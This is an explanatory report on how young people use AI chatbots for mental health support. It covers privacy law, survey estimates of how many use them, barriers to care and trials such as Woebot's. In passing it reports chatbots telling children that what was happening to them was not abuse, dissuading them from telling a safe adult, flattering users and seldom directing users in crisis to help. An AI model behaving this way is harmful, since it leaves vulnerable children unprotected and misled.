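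In the United States, health privacy law does not usually protect what people tell a chatbot. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds hospitals, insurers and the firms that handle data for them. By OpenAI's count, 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, under the same default privacy settings as for any other request, according to *The health AI agent rush* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In January 2026 OpenAI added ChatGPT Health, which can connect to a user's medical records. HIPAA does not apply to it because OpenAI is neither a provider nor a provider's contractor when it offers the service to the public, as JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI* explains. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* says much the same of consumer health chatbots generally.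 When a patient copies a hospital record into ChatGPT Health, HIPAA does not protect the copy, and OpenAI's own terms, which it can change, govern it instead, according to *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), an article that the Electronic Privacy Information Center republished.

The rules are normally different for a chatbot that a clinic supplies to its patients, because the company then handles data on the clinic's behalf. In Europe and the UK, data protection law covers chatbot companies whether or not a clinic is involved. It gives health information extra protection and lets users see or delete their data and object to its use. This is more protection than most American teenagers have, but less than a therapist's duty of confidentiality provides.

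Regulators have mostly acted against companies other than the major language model developers. King and colleagues counted three companies that the US Federal Trade Commission had forced to delete personal data and the algorithms built on it, and none was a major developer. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million after finding that it lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data and had no working age check. Online therapy with a human doesn't guarantee privacy either. BetterHelp, which connects clients with therapists online, paid $7.8 million to settle the Commission's charge that it had shared clients' health information with advertisers such as Facebook after promising to keep it private.

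Participants in *Designing Chatbots to Treat Depression in Youth* tended to see a chatbot as more private than a therapist, and few raised privacy concerns. The researchers could not tell whether the others were unconcerned or assumed their data would be safe. A chatbot may well be more private for young people who want to keep something from a parent, but a therapist is the safer choice for information that police or a court might want.

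### Not recognising a problem

A young person who has come to see months of misery as normal will not search for "depression". They might type that they are tired all the time and can't be bothered with friends. A generative chatbot can connect the two and ask how long this has been going on, without an adult having to notice first.

Evidence that chatbots help young people recognise a real illness is thin, and the best examples are worrying as well as hopeful. *Children Are Turning To AI Chatbots For Mental Health Support* (Martin, 2026) reports that a girl of 12 told Childline, a British helpline for children, that ChatGPT had said she might have anxiety or depression. She added, "It's made me start thinking that I might?" The article also reports that children had used AI to "diagnose" eating disorders. The girl may have been ill and needed that nudge, or she may have been having an ordinary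 bad month and acquired a label for it. It was good that she then spoke to a person.

The same mechanism fails if the chatbot's answer is reassuring and wrong. Childline heard from children whose chatbot had told them that what was happening to them was not abuse. These children were already worried enough to contact a helpline, so their cases can't show how often chatbots give such answers. A chatbot also works only from what the user types, whereas a teacher can see that a pupil has stopped eating lunch.

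### Cost, travel and opening hours

Chatbots lower the barriers of cost, time and travel most simply. The main general-purpose chatbots have free versions and answer at any hour, so a teenager can use one without missing a lesson, asking for a lift or discussing a fee with anyone.

The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) reports a survey by the research company Surgo Health of more than 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 24. Respondents who used AI while struggling with their mental health said they faced more obstacles to professional help, such as its price and too little support from parents or other caregivers. Many said AI felt easier than talking to people they knew, or let them avoid being a burden. This suggests that chatbots reach young people whom services miss, but it doesn't show that they get anything equivalent to the care they could not afford. A free chatbot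 removes the price of a conversation, but it doesn't reduce the price of a psychologist's assessment or the distance to the nearest psychologist.

### Waiting, and not knowing where to go

A chatbot has no queue, so it could give a young person something to use between referral and treatment. The English teenagers on waiting lists filled that gap with websites and breathing exercises. A chatbot could explain what an assessment involves, help list symptoms, or go through CBT exercises.

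Using a chatbot does not move a teenager up a waiting list, and any relief may not last. In the Surgo survey, young people often felt better straight after using AI, but this did not consistently lead to a good experience over time. Neutral or negative experiences were more common when AI took the place of care. Surgo researcher Shums Alikhan told the interviewer Stephanie Hepburn that one young person spoke of "temporary relief" without much benefit in the long run. People who use a chatbot as a substitute may have had worse problems or less support to begin with, so the survey can't isolate the chatbot's effect.

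Not knowing where to go looks like the easiest barrier for a chatbot to lower, because the chatbot can supply the missing information. It can explain what a school nurse does, that a GP can refer someone to CAMHS, or that some American states let minors start counselling on their own. Alikhan reported that young people who used AI as a substitute for care were two and a half times more likely to say they had not known that professional help was possible. Many of the young people who most need this information are therefore already using AI.

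Chatbots don't reliably direct young people to care. The Jed Foundation's chief medical officer, Laura Erickson-Schroth, said that general-purpose AI tools often serve as "endpoints rather than pathways" to support. When Brewster and colleagues staged emergencies, general-purpose chatbots usually named a specific source of help, but companion chatbots seldom did. In *AI can be a bridge to care*, Sgaier argues that chatbots could help more young people find care by connecting them with human support. Even good directions help only if care is available. Connie Muttock of the Centre for Young Lives, a British research organisation, told Martin that chatbots could offer a stigma-free way into the right support, but that the treatment gap for children's mental health was 55%.

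### What a conversation cannot supply

A chatbot can't examine anyone. An underactive thyroid or anaemia can cause tiredness and low mood that a 15-year-old might take for depression, and checking for either takes a blood test. Testing for a sexually transmitted infection may require a swab or urine sample. A clinician should check blood pressure before prescribing the combined contraceptive pill, and a trained person has to insert a contraceptive implant.

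A chatbot also can't provide a formal diagnosis, however accurate its guess. Schools, insurers and specialist services rely on the judgement of a clinician who has assessed the patient and is accountable for that judgement. For example, a pupil with an anxiety disorder can't normally use a chat transcript to get extra time in exams.

Prescriptions were in the same category until recently. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review). Patients pay from $4.99 a month and upload photographs of their face, and the system chooses from a set of approved treatments that are applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued, then reviews prescriptions after they are issued,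 and later reviews only a weekly sample.

Under-18s are not eligible for Utah's pilot of AI-issued acne prescriptions, which also excludes severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, hopes the system will "one day" open to patients from 13, and the company is exploring birth control but does not yet prescribe it, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The law professor Sara Gerke asked whether the product needed federal approval as a medical device, a requirement that a state can't waive.

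Another Utah pilot covers psychiatric drugs, but only renewals. Legion Health's system cannot diagnose, start a treatment or change a dose, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. It would therefore not help a young person with newly recognised depression. The pharmacist Mohamed Jalloh objects even to renewals. He told Drug Topics (2026) that it would not be prudent for an AI to authorise them, especially in mental health care.

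The Nolla pilot shows that a state can demand better privacy than consumer chatbots offer. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company to sell or lease patients' data and limits transfers to specific cases, such as sending a prescription to a pharmacy. It also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. A teenager who describes self-harm to an ordinary chatbot is not protected by such an agreement.

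A chatbot also cannot protect a child from an abuser. A counsellor who believes a child is in danger can keep them in the room, call social services and make sure somebody answers. An automatic alert to a parent does not protect a child whom that parent is abusing. Childline has also heard from children whose chatbots dissuaded them from telling a safe adult about abuse.

### The barriers that chatbots bring

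Some young people can't use a chatbot, or can use only a poor one. OpenAI bars children under 13 and requires a parent's permission for anyone under 18, though teenagers can easily ignore the permission rule. Anthropic does not allow users under 18. Strict age checks would enforce these limits, but they would also turn away teenagers who have nobody else to ask.

Purpose-built chatbots are often harder to reach than general-purpose ones. American law generally requires a company to get a parent's consent before it collects personal data online from a child under 13, and when a clinic provides the app, the clinic's own consent rules usually apply too. If a girl avoids the counsellor because she expects a phone call to her mother, an app that requires her mother's signature doesn't remove that barrier. Safeguards can have the same effect. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Utah is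 testing ElizaChat, a mental health chatbot for young people that immediately escalates high-risk situations to trusted adults. A careful clinic would probably insist on this safeguard, but it involves the adults some users were trying to avoid.

Money can still be a barrier. Free versions usually limit use of the best model, and a teenager without a bank card can't subscribe without somebody finding out. Every chatbot also needs a device and a connection. In a household that shares one phone, a girl who wants to ask about contraception has to wait her turn and then delete the chat. Teenagers in the poorer parts of Africa and India, where there may be no psychologist within reach, are less likely to have their own phone and reliable data, so chatbots may improve access least where care is scarcest.

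Language models learn from text, and there is far more of it in English than in Hausa or Twi. Their answers tend to contain more mistakes in languages with little written material online, and a pupil in northern Nigeria who reads only Hausa has few ways to check those answers.

Other young people have access to chatbots but don't want to use them. The Surgo survey grouped young people by how they used AI and how they felt about it, and LGBTQ+ respondents were more likely to fall into a distressed, distrustful group that avoided it. The researchers attributed this to stress and worries about safety and control, not a lack of access.

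## How many young people use chatbots for mental health, and alongside what other help?

By late 2025, an estimated 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, or about 8.2 million people, had asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports this estimate from a survey by RAND, an American research organisation. In November 2025 RAND invited 1,727 young people from a panel that it builds from random samples of household addresses, and 1,009 answered. The survey gave examples of chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the US population.

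Anyone who had asked even one question counted as a user. Among users, 42.8% sought advice at least once a month, or about one in twelve of all respondents, and 5.8% did so daily or almost daily. McBain and colleagues note that 19.8% of young Americans receive professional counselling, similar to the share of respondents who counted as users, though they accept that the two are not equivalent.

RAND did not ask which chatbots people used, but the Surgo Health survey of Americans aged 13 to 24 did. Among those who turned to AI for their mental health, 69% used only general-purpose tools and another 21% combined these with tools designed for mental health, Surgo's Shums Alikhan told Hepburn in *How Are Young People Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health?* In a survey by Common Sense Media, an American online safety group, 12% of teenagers said they used AI companions for emotional or mental health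 support, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*.

### How fast use is growing

McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, found a lower figure, 13.1% of 1,058 people in the same age range. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the increase as taking a year, and the 2026 paper dates the earlier survey to 2024. That date is wrong. The 2025 paper dates the survey to February and March 2025, as does *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025), from Brown University School of Public Health, part of one researcher's university. The surveys were therefore eight or nine months apart.

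A rise of nearly half in that time would be very fast, but the two surveys asked slightly different questions. The earlier one asked about "generative AI" and feeling sad, angry or nervous. The later one asked about AI chatbots and added "stressed". Most pupils feel stressed before an exam, so the added word may have led some people to answer yes who would otherwise have answered no. RAND also drew the earlier sample from two panels and the later one from only one of them.

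The extra users were mostly occasional ones. The share of users who sought advice at least monthly fell from 65.5% in early 2025 to 42.8% in November. Multiplying these figures by the share of respondents who used chatbots at all gives about 8.6% of all respondents in the first survey and 8.2% in the second, so regular use had not grown. Either many young people had tried a chatbot once or twice, or the new wording picked up lighter use.

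Most of the growth was also among the youngest. Judging from the published figures, use roughly doubled among 12- to 17-year-olds, from about 8% to about 16%. Among 18- to 21-year-olds it rose from 22.2% to 24.1%, but the starting figure is uncertain because the first survey had only 147 respondents in that age group.

Younger children also use chatbots, though not necessarily for their mental health. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), although most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13.

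### Why the estimates differ

The lowest estimate comes from English schools. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) covers 24,132 students, mostly aged 11 to 18, who answered the OxWell Student Survey between February and May 2025. Of these, 662 (2.7%) had used a platform such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot for mental health support in the past year.

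The Youth Endowment Fund's *Mental health and experiences of violence* (2025) reports a figure nine times as high, 25%, from a survey of nearly 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales. The Fund is a charity that works to prevent youth violence. Shepparton News (2026) reported on an Australian poll that found a similar share, 29%, among teenagers in New South Wales.

Two other American surveys fall between these extremes. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers, found that 12% had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot. Surgo Health also found 12%, but accounts of its survey disagree about which group that figure describes. The Jed Foundation, a suicide prevention charity that worked on the survey, gives it as the share of young people who reported mental health struggles, Alikhan as the share of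 the whole sample, and MindSite News as the share of AI users. If the charity is right, the share of all young people is lower than 12%.

The highest figure by far comes from a separate survey of more than 5,500 American pupils. The Jed Foundation (2026) reported in July that nearly three in five of them had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely.

| Survey | Respondents | Dates | What counted | Share |
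|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okechukwu and colleagues | 24,132 students, mostly 11–18, England | February–May 2025 | Mental health support from an AI platform, past year | 2.7% |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 aged 13–17, US | September–October 2025 | Emotional support or advice from a chatbot, ever | 12% |
| Surgo Health, in Hepburn | 1,340 aged 13–24, US | October–November 2025 | Turning to generative AI with mental health concerns | 12% |
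| McBain and colleagues, first survey | 1,058 aged 12–21, US | February–March 2025 | Advice or help from generative AI when sad, angry or nervous, ever | 13.1% |
| McBain and colleagues, second survey | 1,009 aged 12–21, US | November 2025 | Advice from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, ever | 19.2% |
| Youth Endowment Fund | Nearly 11,000 aged 13–17, England and Wales | Published December 2025 | Mental health support from a chatbot, past year | 25% |
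| The Jed Foundation | More than 5,500 pupils, 21 US schools and districts | October 2025–April 2026 | Using AI when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 60% |

Much of the variation comes from wording. NPR interviewed Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas who was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT "Will I be OK? Will my GPA still be fine?" He could answer yes to RAND's question because he was nervous and wanted reassurance. But he might not think of this as mental health support, so he could answer no to the survey in English schools. The Jed Foundation's category is broader still, because it could include a pupil who used ChatGPT for an essay while stressed but never mentioned the stress. Its figure of nearly 60% is too high to use as an estimate of how many pupils seek help from AI.

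Okechukwu and colleagues think their figure is low partly because of how they framed the survey. Many surveys start with AI and ask what people use it for, whereas OxWell started with mental health support and listed AI among sources ranging from websites to specialist services. This explanation is reasonable, but the Youth Endowment Fund also asked about support and got 25%.

Differences in age and survey date can't fully explain the gap between the two British figures either. More than half of the OxWell students (55.7%) were in the school years for ages 11 to 14. Even if all 662 chatbot users had been older, they would make up only about 6% of the older students. If use then doubled during 2025, as it seems to have done among American teenagers, the figure would reach 12%, half of the Fund's.

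The rest of the difference probably comes from the lists of options and the samples. The Fund's question covered online support, and its list was short enough for a chatbot to stand out. *1 in 4 teens turning to AI chatbots for mental health support* (Friedman, 2025) reports 22% for websites, 18% for forums and 15% for mental health apps. Students working through a longer list that includes friends, teachers and doctors may pass over the chatbot. The OxWell schools were mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool and were not a random sample. A quarter of the students who took part never reached the question about AI.

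The 2.7% is best read as the share of English students who, in early 2025, thought of a chatbot as a source of mental health support. RAND's 19.2% is the share of young Americans who had ever turned to one when they felt bad. The American figure is closer to what most people mean by using a chatbot for mental health, although it includes many people with ordinary worries.

Estimates from surveys of people who volunteer online vary even more. According to *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a recent review found estimates from 3% to 70% of AI users, with an overall figure of roughly 27%. The share of all people would be lower, since the review's figure covers only those who already use AI. Golden and Aboujaoude add that researchers often can't verify who is answering such surveys.

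### Who turns to chatbots most

In the second RAND survey, 25.0% of girls and young women had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of boys and young men (adjusted odds ratio 2.10). McBain and colleagues suggest this may be because mental health conditions are more common among girls. Pew found that teenage boys and girls generally used chatbots for the same things, so the difference may depend on how researchers ask.

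Use rises with age. In the RAND survey, the odds of use were 3.65 times as high at 18 to 21 as at 12 to 14. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows a similar pattern, with 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds getting emotional support from chatbots in autumn 2025 and 20% of adults under 30 in February 2026. Older users have more mental health problems and less parental supervision.

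Ethnic minorities often use chatbots more than white people do, but not on every measure. In England, Asian students had 3.27 times the odds of use that white students had, and every other minority group also had higher odds than white students. In the Pew survey of American teenagers, 21% of Black respondents had got emotional support from a chatbot, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 8% of white respondents. The second RAND survey found no reliable difference between Black and white respondents in whether they had ever used one. Black users were much more likely to use one at least monthly, though that result is based on 16 Black users. The Surgo survey also found more frequent use among Black respondents, 18% of whom used AI at least weekly to talk through something emotional, compared with 6% of white respondents.

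In nearly every survey, distressed young people use chatbots more than others do. The OxWell researchers estimated how strongly each circumstance was associated with chatbot use while holding the others constant. Because so few students used chatbots, their odds ratios show roughly how many times as likely students in a given circumstance were to use one as other students.

| Students who | Adjusted odds ratio for using AI for support |
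|---|---|
| Were trans or gender diverse | 2.24 |
| Often did not have secure access to food | 1.87 |
| Often felt lonely | 1.58 |
| Had ever harmed themselves | 1.39 |

The odds also rose by 46% for each standard deviation increase in score on a questionnaire about depression and anxiety symptoms. Occasional bullying raised the odds too, but frequent bullying did not reliably do so.

The Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* found that 38% of victims of serious violence and 44% of those who had committed it had used a chatbot for mental health support, compared with 23% of other teenagers. Victims and perpetrators are also the teenagers most likely to have a diagnosed condition, so violence may not be what leads them to a chatbot.

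Neuroscience News' *Young People Turn to AI for Mental Health Support* reports that 18% of 675 students at two American colleges used AI for their mental health. The odds of doing so were about two and a half times as high for students with severe depression as for others. The strongest predictor was frequent use of AI for any purpose, which was associated with at least eleven times the odds of using it for mental health. Someone who already has ChatGPT open for coursework can turn to it without first deciding to seek help.

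Findings on LGBTQ+ young people are mixed. The English trans students were more likely to use chatbots for support, but 47% of LGBTQ+ respondents in the Surgo survey either had never used AI or belonged to the wary group that seldom used it, as Vilcarino (2026) reported in *How Teens and Young People Use AI Tools for Learning*. Trans people are only part of the LGBTQ+ group. Some LGBTQ+ young people may avoid AI altogether, while others who have few people to talk to rely on it.

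### What users think of the advice, and whom they tell

In the second RAND survey, 91.7% of users found the advice helpful, but most called it somewhat helpful (66.7%) rather than very helpful (25.0%). Among the English students who rated their support, only 55.9% called it helpful, while 31.4% said it was neither helpful nor unhelpful and 12.8% found it unhelpful.

The difference may come largely from the answer options. RAND's respondents could choose "very", "somewhat" or "not" helpful, so anyone who thought the advice was just all right had to choose between "somewhat" and "not", and most people probably lean towards the more polite answer. The OxWell scale had a neutral midpoint. Both surveys measure satisfaction rather than recovery, and McBain and colleagues point out that chatbots' tendency to flatter users could inflate satisfaction.

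Surgo's respondents were less happy. Half felt neutral or negative about the support, and one in three wished they had not used it, according to Sgaier. One said it felt "like putting a band-aid on a giant gash". Vilcarino reports that 69% in the same survey found AI helpful. Both findings could be true, since respondents' relief did not always last.

In the second RAND survey, 63.3% of young people who used chatbots for mental health had told nobody, 28.0% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Those who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were no more likely than others to have told anyone. A doctor treating a depressed 17-year-old may therefore not know that the patient is also taking advice from ChatGPT, and will not correct bad advice unless the subject comes up.

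In the Pew survey, 58% of parents were not comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and 18% were. Among parents in the poorest households, 30% were comfortable with it. Of all the parents surveyed, 28% were unsure whether their teenager used chatbots at all.

The American surveys may also underestimate use. Pew and RAND both reached under-18s through an adult in the household, and teenagers who have told nobody that they use chatbots for mental health may be reluctant to admit it in a questionnaire a parent arranged. OxWell students answered at school without giving their names, which should have made honesty easier, yet OxWell's figure is the lowest.

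### Substitute or supplement

Okechukwu and colleagues conclude that chatbots supplement other help rather than replace it. Of the 662 English students who had used AI, 92.1% had also had other support in the past year. Nearly half (46.1%) had used health or social care services, and most of the rest had turned to school, community groups, friends or family. Another 16.5% had used only online sources, and about half of these, 52 students, had used only AI.

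These figures show that most young users are not cut off from other people, at least among students who see the chatbot as support. They are weaker evidence that students used the chatbot and other help together. A girl who talked to a friend about a break-up in October and to ChatGPT about self-harm in March counts as having both, even if the friend knows nothing about the self-harm. A boy who saw a counsellor once, hated it and switched to a chatbot also counts. The survey's wording may also have missed people who use a chatbot instead of seeking other help, because someone who types a worry into ChatGPT might not report having sought help at all.

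In Surgo's survey, by contrast, a third of users turned to AI in place of professional care and two-thirds used it alongside that care, according to Alikhan. Vilcarino puts the share who used it exclusively at 37%. If 12% of the whole sample used AI for mental health, that third is only about 50 people. Alikhan said that substitution was more likely among younger respondents, boys, Black and Hispanic respondents and those in financial hardship. Boys may therefore depend on chatbots more than girls do, even if girls use them more, which would fit the evidence that boys find it harder to confide in a person.

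The two surveys disagree less than they seem to, because "other help" can mean a therapist or a best friend. Only 8% of the English users had no other support of any kind, but 54% had no help from health or social care services. A study that counts only professional care would therefore class more than half of them as using chatbots as a substitute for other help. A study that also counts friends will nearly always find that chatbots supplement other help.

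In RAND's second survey, 27.7% of respondents who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the past six months had used a chatbot for advice, compared with about 17% of the others. Their odds of using one were still almost twice as high (odds ratio 1.89) after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and location. But only 54 of the 184 chatbot users in that analysis (29%) had talked to a doctor. Many of the rest will have had everyday worries, such as nerves about a test, and didn't need to see one.

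Calling a chatbot a substitute also implies that the young person would otherwise have got other help. Sgaier reports that 65% of the young people who turned to AI for their mental health did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Vilcarino adds that 46% had asked a parent or caregiver for help and not received support. For them the alternative may have been talking to no one, in which case the chatbot did not replace other help. It could still do harm if they stopped looking for help, either because they felt some relief or because the chatbot, like many, did not suggest professional help.

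Young people on waiting lists are the hardest to classify, because a chatbot they use as a substitute for treatment would become a supplement once treatment began. In the Youth Endowment Fund's survey, 53% of teenagers with a diagnosed condition were receiving no treatment or support, and about half of those were waiting for it. The Fund's figures do not show how many of those waiting used chatbots.

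In the American college study, students who had ever had therapy had about twice the odds of using AI for their mental health (odds ratio 2.21), while being in therapy at the time made no reliable difference. Some of the students who had been in therapy may have switched to a chatbot. Others may have had problems for longer than their classmates, but the data aren't enough to distinguish the two groups.

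These surveys questioned each person only once, so they can't show whether chatbot use led to distress or distress led to chatbot use. In the Jed Foundation's survey, pupils who used AI for emotional support had poorer mental health and were more likely to have had suicidal thoughts. Kayla Anderson, who led that research, told NPR that AI use might be worsening their mental health or that distressed pupils might be turning to AI. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, thinks early data from other researchers suggest both are happening. The link between using chatbots and seeing doctors is also hard to interpret. A chatbot might have persuaded a teenager to make an appointment, or the teenager might have started using one while waiting for an appointment.

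Among English users, 63.2% wanted more support. Students who had harmed themselves had about twice the odds of wanting it, as did those who often felt lonely. Their need may have been greater from the start, so the figure does not show that the chatbot failed them, but it does not suggest that the chatbot gave them enough support either. To find out whether chatbots lead young people towards care or away from it, researchers would have to follow the same people over months, starting before they first confided in one.

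## Do chatbots built for mental health support help young people?

Researchers have run dozens of randomised trials of chatbots built for mental health support. Unlike surveys, these trials can show whether using a chatbot helps, because chance decides who gets one, so the groups should be alike in other ways. On average, chatbot users' symptoms improved slightly more than those of people who got an ebook, a web page or nothing. But few trials focused on under-18s, and hardly any tested the generative AI that teenagers now use.

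### What the pooled trials found

Feng and colleagues found 31 trials published up to January 2025, with 29,637 participants in 18 countries and regions. They combined the results in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which more precise trials count for more. People who had used a chatbot finished with less mental distress than those who had not (standardized mean difference −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.46 to −0.24). The effects on depression (−0.43), anxiety (−0.37) and stress (−0.41) were similar.

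In the trial by Gleason and colleagues, teenagers' PHQ-8 depression scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so an SMD of −0.43 would amount to roughly 2 points. A 15-year-old who would otherwise have scored 11 would score 9, just below the usual threshold for concern, but one who would otherwise have scored 20 would still be well above it at 18. Chatbots reduced distress more than they improved positive outcomes. Their effect on life satisfaction and well-being was small (0.12), and they had no reliable effect on positive mood or on people's confidence in their own abilities.

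This evidence is weaker than the total number of participants makes it look. Only 21 trials, with 5,929 participants, contributed to the average for distress, and 19 of the 31 trials had fewer than 200 participants. The samples also varied widely in age and included groups as different as young cancer survivors, women facing violence from a partner and patients with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Feng and colleagues gave no separate result for under-18s.

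The trials' results also differed from one another. For depression, I² was 81%, meaning that about 81% of the variation between trials reflects real differences rather than chance. Some chatbots must have worked much better than others, at least for some people, and the average of −0.43 may not describe any of them well.

Chatbots did better than waiting lists and written information, but not reliably better than active comparisons such as usual treatment. People on a trial's waiting list know they are getting nothing and may be disappointed, while people with a new app may feel better simply because they have been given something. These reactions probably account for part of the average benefit. Chatbots may still be useful even though they did not reliably beat usual treatment, because usual treatment may also have helped.

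Feng and colleagues judged 25 of the 31 trials to be at high risk of bias. Participants rated their own mood knowing whether they had been given a chatbot, so their hopes could have affected their ratings. In 17 trials, more than a fifth of the chatbot group dropped out. If the people who left were those who felt worse, the chatbot would look more effective than it was. The researchers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low to low. A statistical test also suggested that some trials with disappointing results were never published, although correcting for this barely changed the average effect.

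The review could not estimate how long the benefit lasts because too few trials followed people up in the same way. A trial of adults suggests that the benefit may fade quickly. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* (Tong, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports on 285 people in Hong Kong aged 18 or over who either used ten short rule-based chatbots, one a day, or were on a waiting list. After ten days, the chatbot group had fewer depressive symptoms than the waiting-list group (an effect of −0.26), but the groups no longer differed reliably at a follow-up a few weeks after the start.

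The review has even less evidence on generative chatbots. Only two of its three generative trials supplied data on overall distress. Together they showed the largest effect of any type of chatbot, but the range of plausible effects on depression was wide enough to include no benefit. One of those trials was also an outlier, and when Feng and colleagues removed it from their analysis of negative mood, nearly all the disagreement between the remaining trials disappeared. Retrieval-based chatbots had the most consistent effect on depression.

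### The Woebot trial with 13- to 17-year-olds

The most direct evidence on under-18s comes from Gleason and colleagues, who tested the teenage version of Woebot at a children's hospital in Virginia. They randomly assigned 141 patients who had come for help with depression or anxiety, and were not in immediate danger, to four weeks of either Woebot (71 patients) or group CBT by video (70 patients). The average age was 14.6, and 78% were female.

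Woebot taught skills from CBT and related therapies through typed replies and buttons. The CBT groups met for an hour a week with a licensed clinician, who introduced a skill, had the teenagers practise it and set homework. The hospital normally offered six sessions but cut the course to four so that both treatments would be the same length.

The team aimed to recruit 260 participants, expecting about a third to drop out, but recruited only 141. Some teenagers were tired of video calls by 2022, and three withdrew after learning that they would be in the CBT group. A small sample widens the confidence interval, which makes non-inferiority harder to show, so the shortfall doesn't explain why Woebot was found non-inferior.

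Both groups' PHQ-8 scores improved by similar amounts.

| Group | Average score before | Average score after four weeks | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | 10.65 | 8.75 | 1.90 |
| Group CBT | 11.16 | 9.42 | 1.74 |

Woebot users finished 0.67 points lower than the therapy group and met the 2-point margin for non-inferiority. This doesn't prove that the chatbot works, because the trial would also have found Woebot non-inferior if neither treatment had any effect and the two groups finished level. The teenagers' scores could plausibly have fallen by about 1.8 points with no help at all, since people tend to seek treatment when they feel at their worst, and many then improve anyway.

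If the CBT didn't work, being no worse than CBT doesn't show that the chatbot helped. Other trials have shown that CBT helps depressed adolescents, and Gleason and colleagues cite evidence that short courses can help too. But their trial had no untreated group, so it could not test whether this four-session version helped.

The margin makes the problem worse. Researchers normally choose a margin smaller than the benefit they expect from the established treatment, so that a new treatment must preserve some of that benefit to pass. Here the margin was 2 points, but the CBT group improved by only 1.74. An app whose users' scores did not change would have finished 1.74 points behind CBT, which is within the margin. Such an app would usually have failed in a trial of 141 people, because the confidence interval would have extended past 2 points, but it could pass in a trial of several thousand,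 where the interval would be much narrower.

Gleason and colleagues took the margin from the protocol of a trial comparing counselling with CBT for moderate or severe depression in primary care. Those patients probably had more room to improve than teenagers whose starting scores averaged about 11, so a 2-point loss would have been a smaller share of their benefit.

Woebot did better than the margin required. The interval suggests that its users were unlikely to have finished more than about a point behind the CBT group, so teenagers probably improved about as much with Woebot as with the video groups. It is still unproven that either treatment caused the improvement. If the teenagers would have got worse without help, the true benefit could be larger than the table shows.

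The paper gives the upper limit of the main confidence interval as 0.82 in the abstract and 0.96 in the results. The second is probably right, because an interval of this kind should normally be symmetric around the estimate, and −2.30 and 0.96 are each 1.63 points from −0.67. Both upper limits are well inside the margin, so the discrepancy does not affect the conclusion.

Missing data are a bigger concern. The team had no complete final score for 40 of the 141 teenagers (28%), in 12 cases because an automatic reminder had failed. It estimated each missing score five times from other information about the teenager and averaged the results, which tends to make a finding look more certain than it is. Three other analyses still favoured Woebot slightly. In one, which included only teenagers with complete scores, Woebot users finished 1.49 points lower than the CBT group. These checks do not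 make up for the lack of an untreated group.

The teenagers who began with scores of 10 or more improved most. Their average fell from 14.80 to 11.00 with Woebot and from 13.23 to 10.32 with CBT. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because people selected for a high score tend to score closer to the average the next time. After four weeks, both averages were still above the threshold for concern, so many of these teenagers still needed help.

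Several of the authors worked for Woebot Health, which had an interest in the result, and one of these employees, Megan Flom, helped analyse the data. However, the team registered the trial and set the margin before the trial began, which limited its freedom to pick a flattering result. An independent team is unlikely to repeat the trial with an untreated group now that the company has closed its app.

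### A chatbot with human helpers in Jordan

The World Health Organization (WHO) has tested a programme called STARS, which combines a rule-based chatbot with phone calls from trained helpers. The chatbot, Salam, teaches CBT skills such as calming strong emotions, planning activities and questioning negative thoughts in ten lessons of about 20 minutes each. The helpers, who are not mental health specialists, make five short calls to encourage the user.

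WHO originally planned to test the STARS chatbot with 15- to 18-year-olds in Jordanian schools, according to *Evaluation of a Guided Chatbot Intervention for Young People in Jordan* (de Graaff, Habashneh and colleagues, 2025). The pandemic ruled out testing in schools, and it was hard to recruit minors in other ways, so the researchers chose 18- to 21-year-olds as the closest practical group, which left out the minors who most needed the evidence.

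This small trial tested whether a larger one was practical. Thirty distressed young people got STARS, a chatbot program, and 30 got a web page about depression and anxiety. Only 11 STARS users finished at least eight lessons, and 4 took all five calls. After eight weeks, the groups did not differ reliably on any mental health measure, but the trial was too small to show much.

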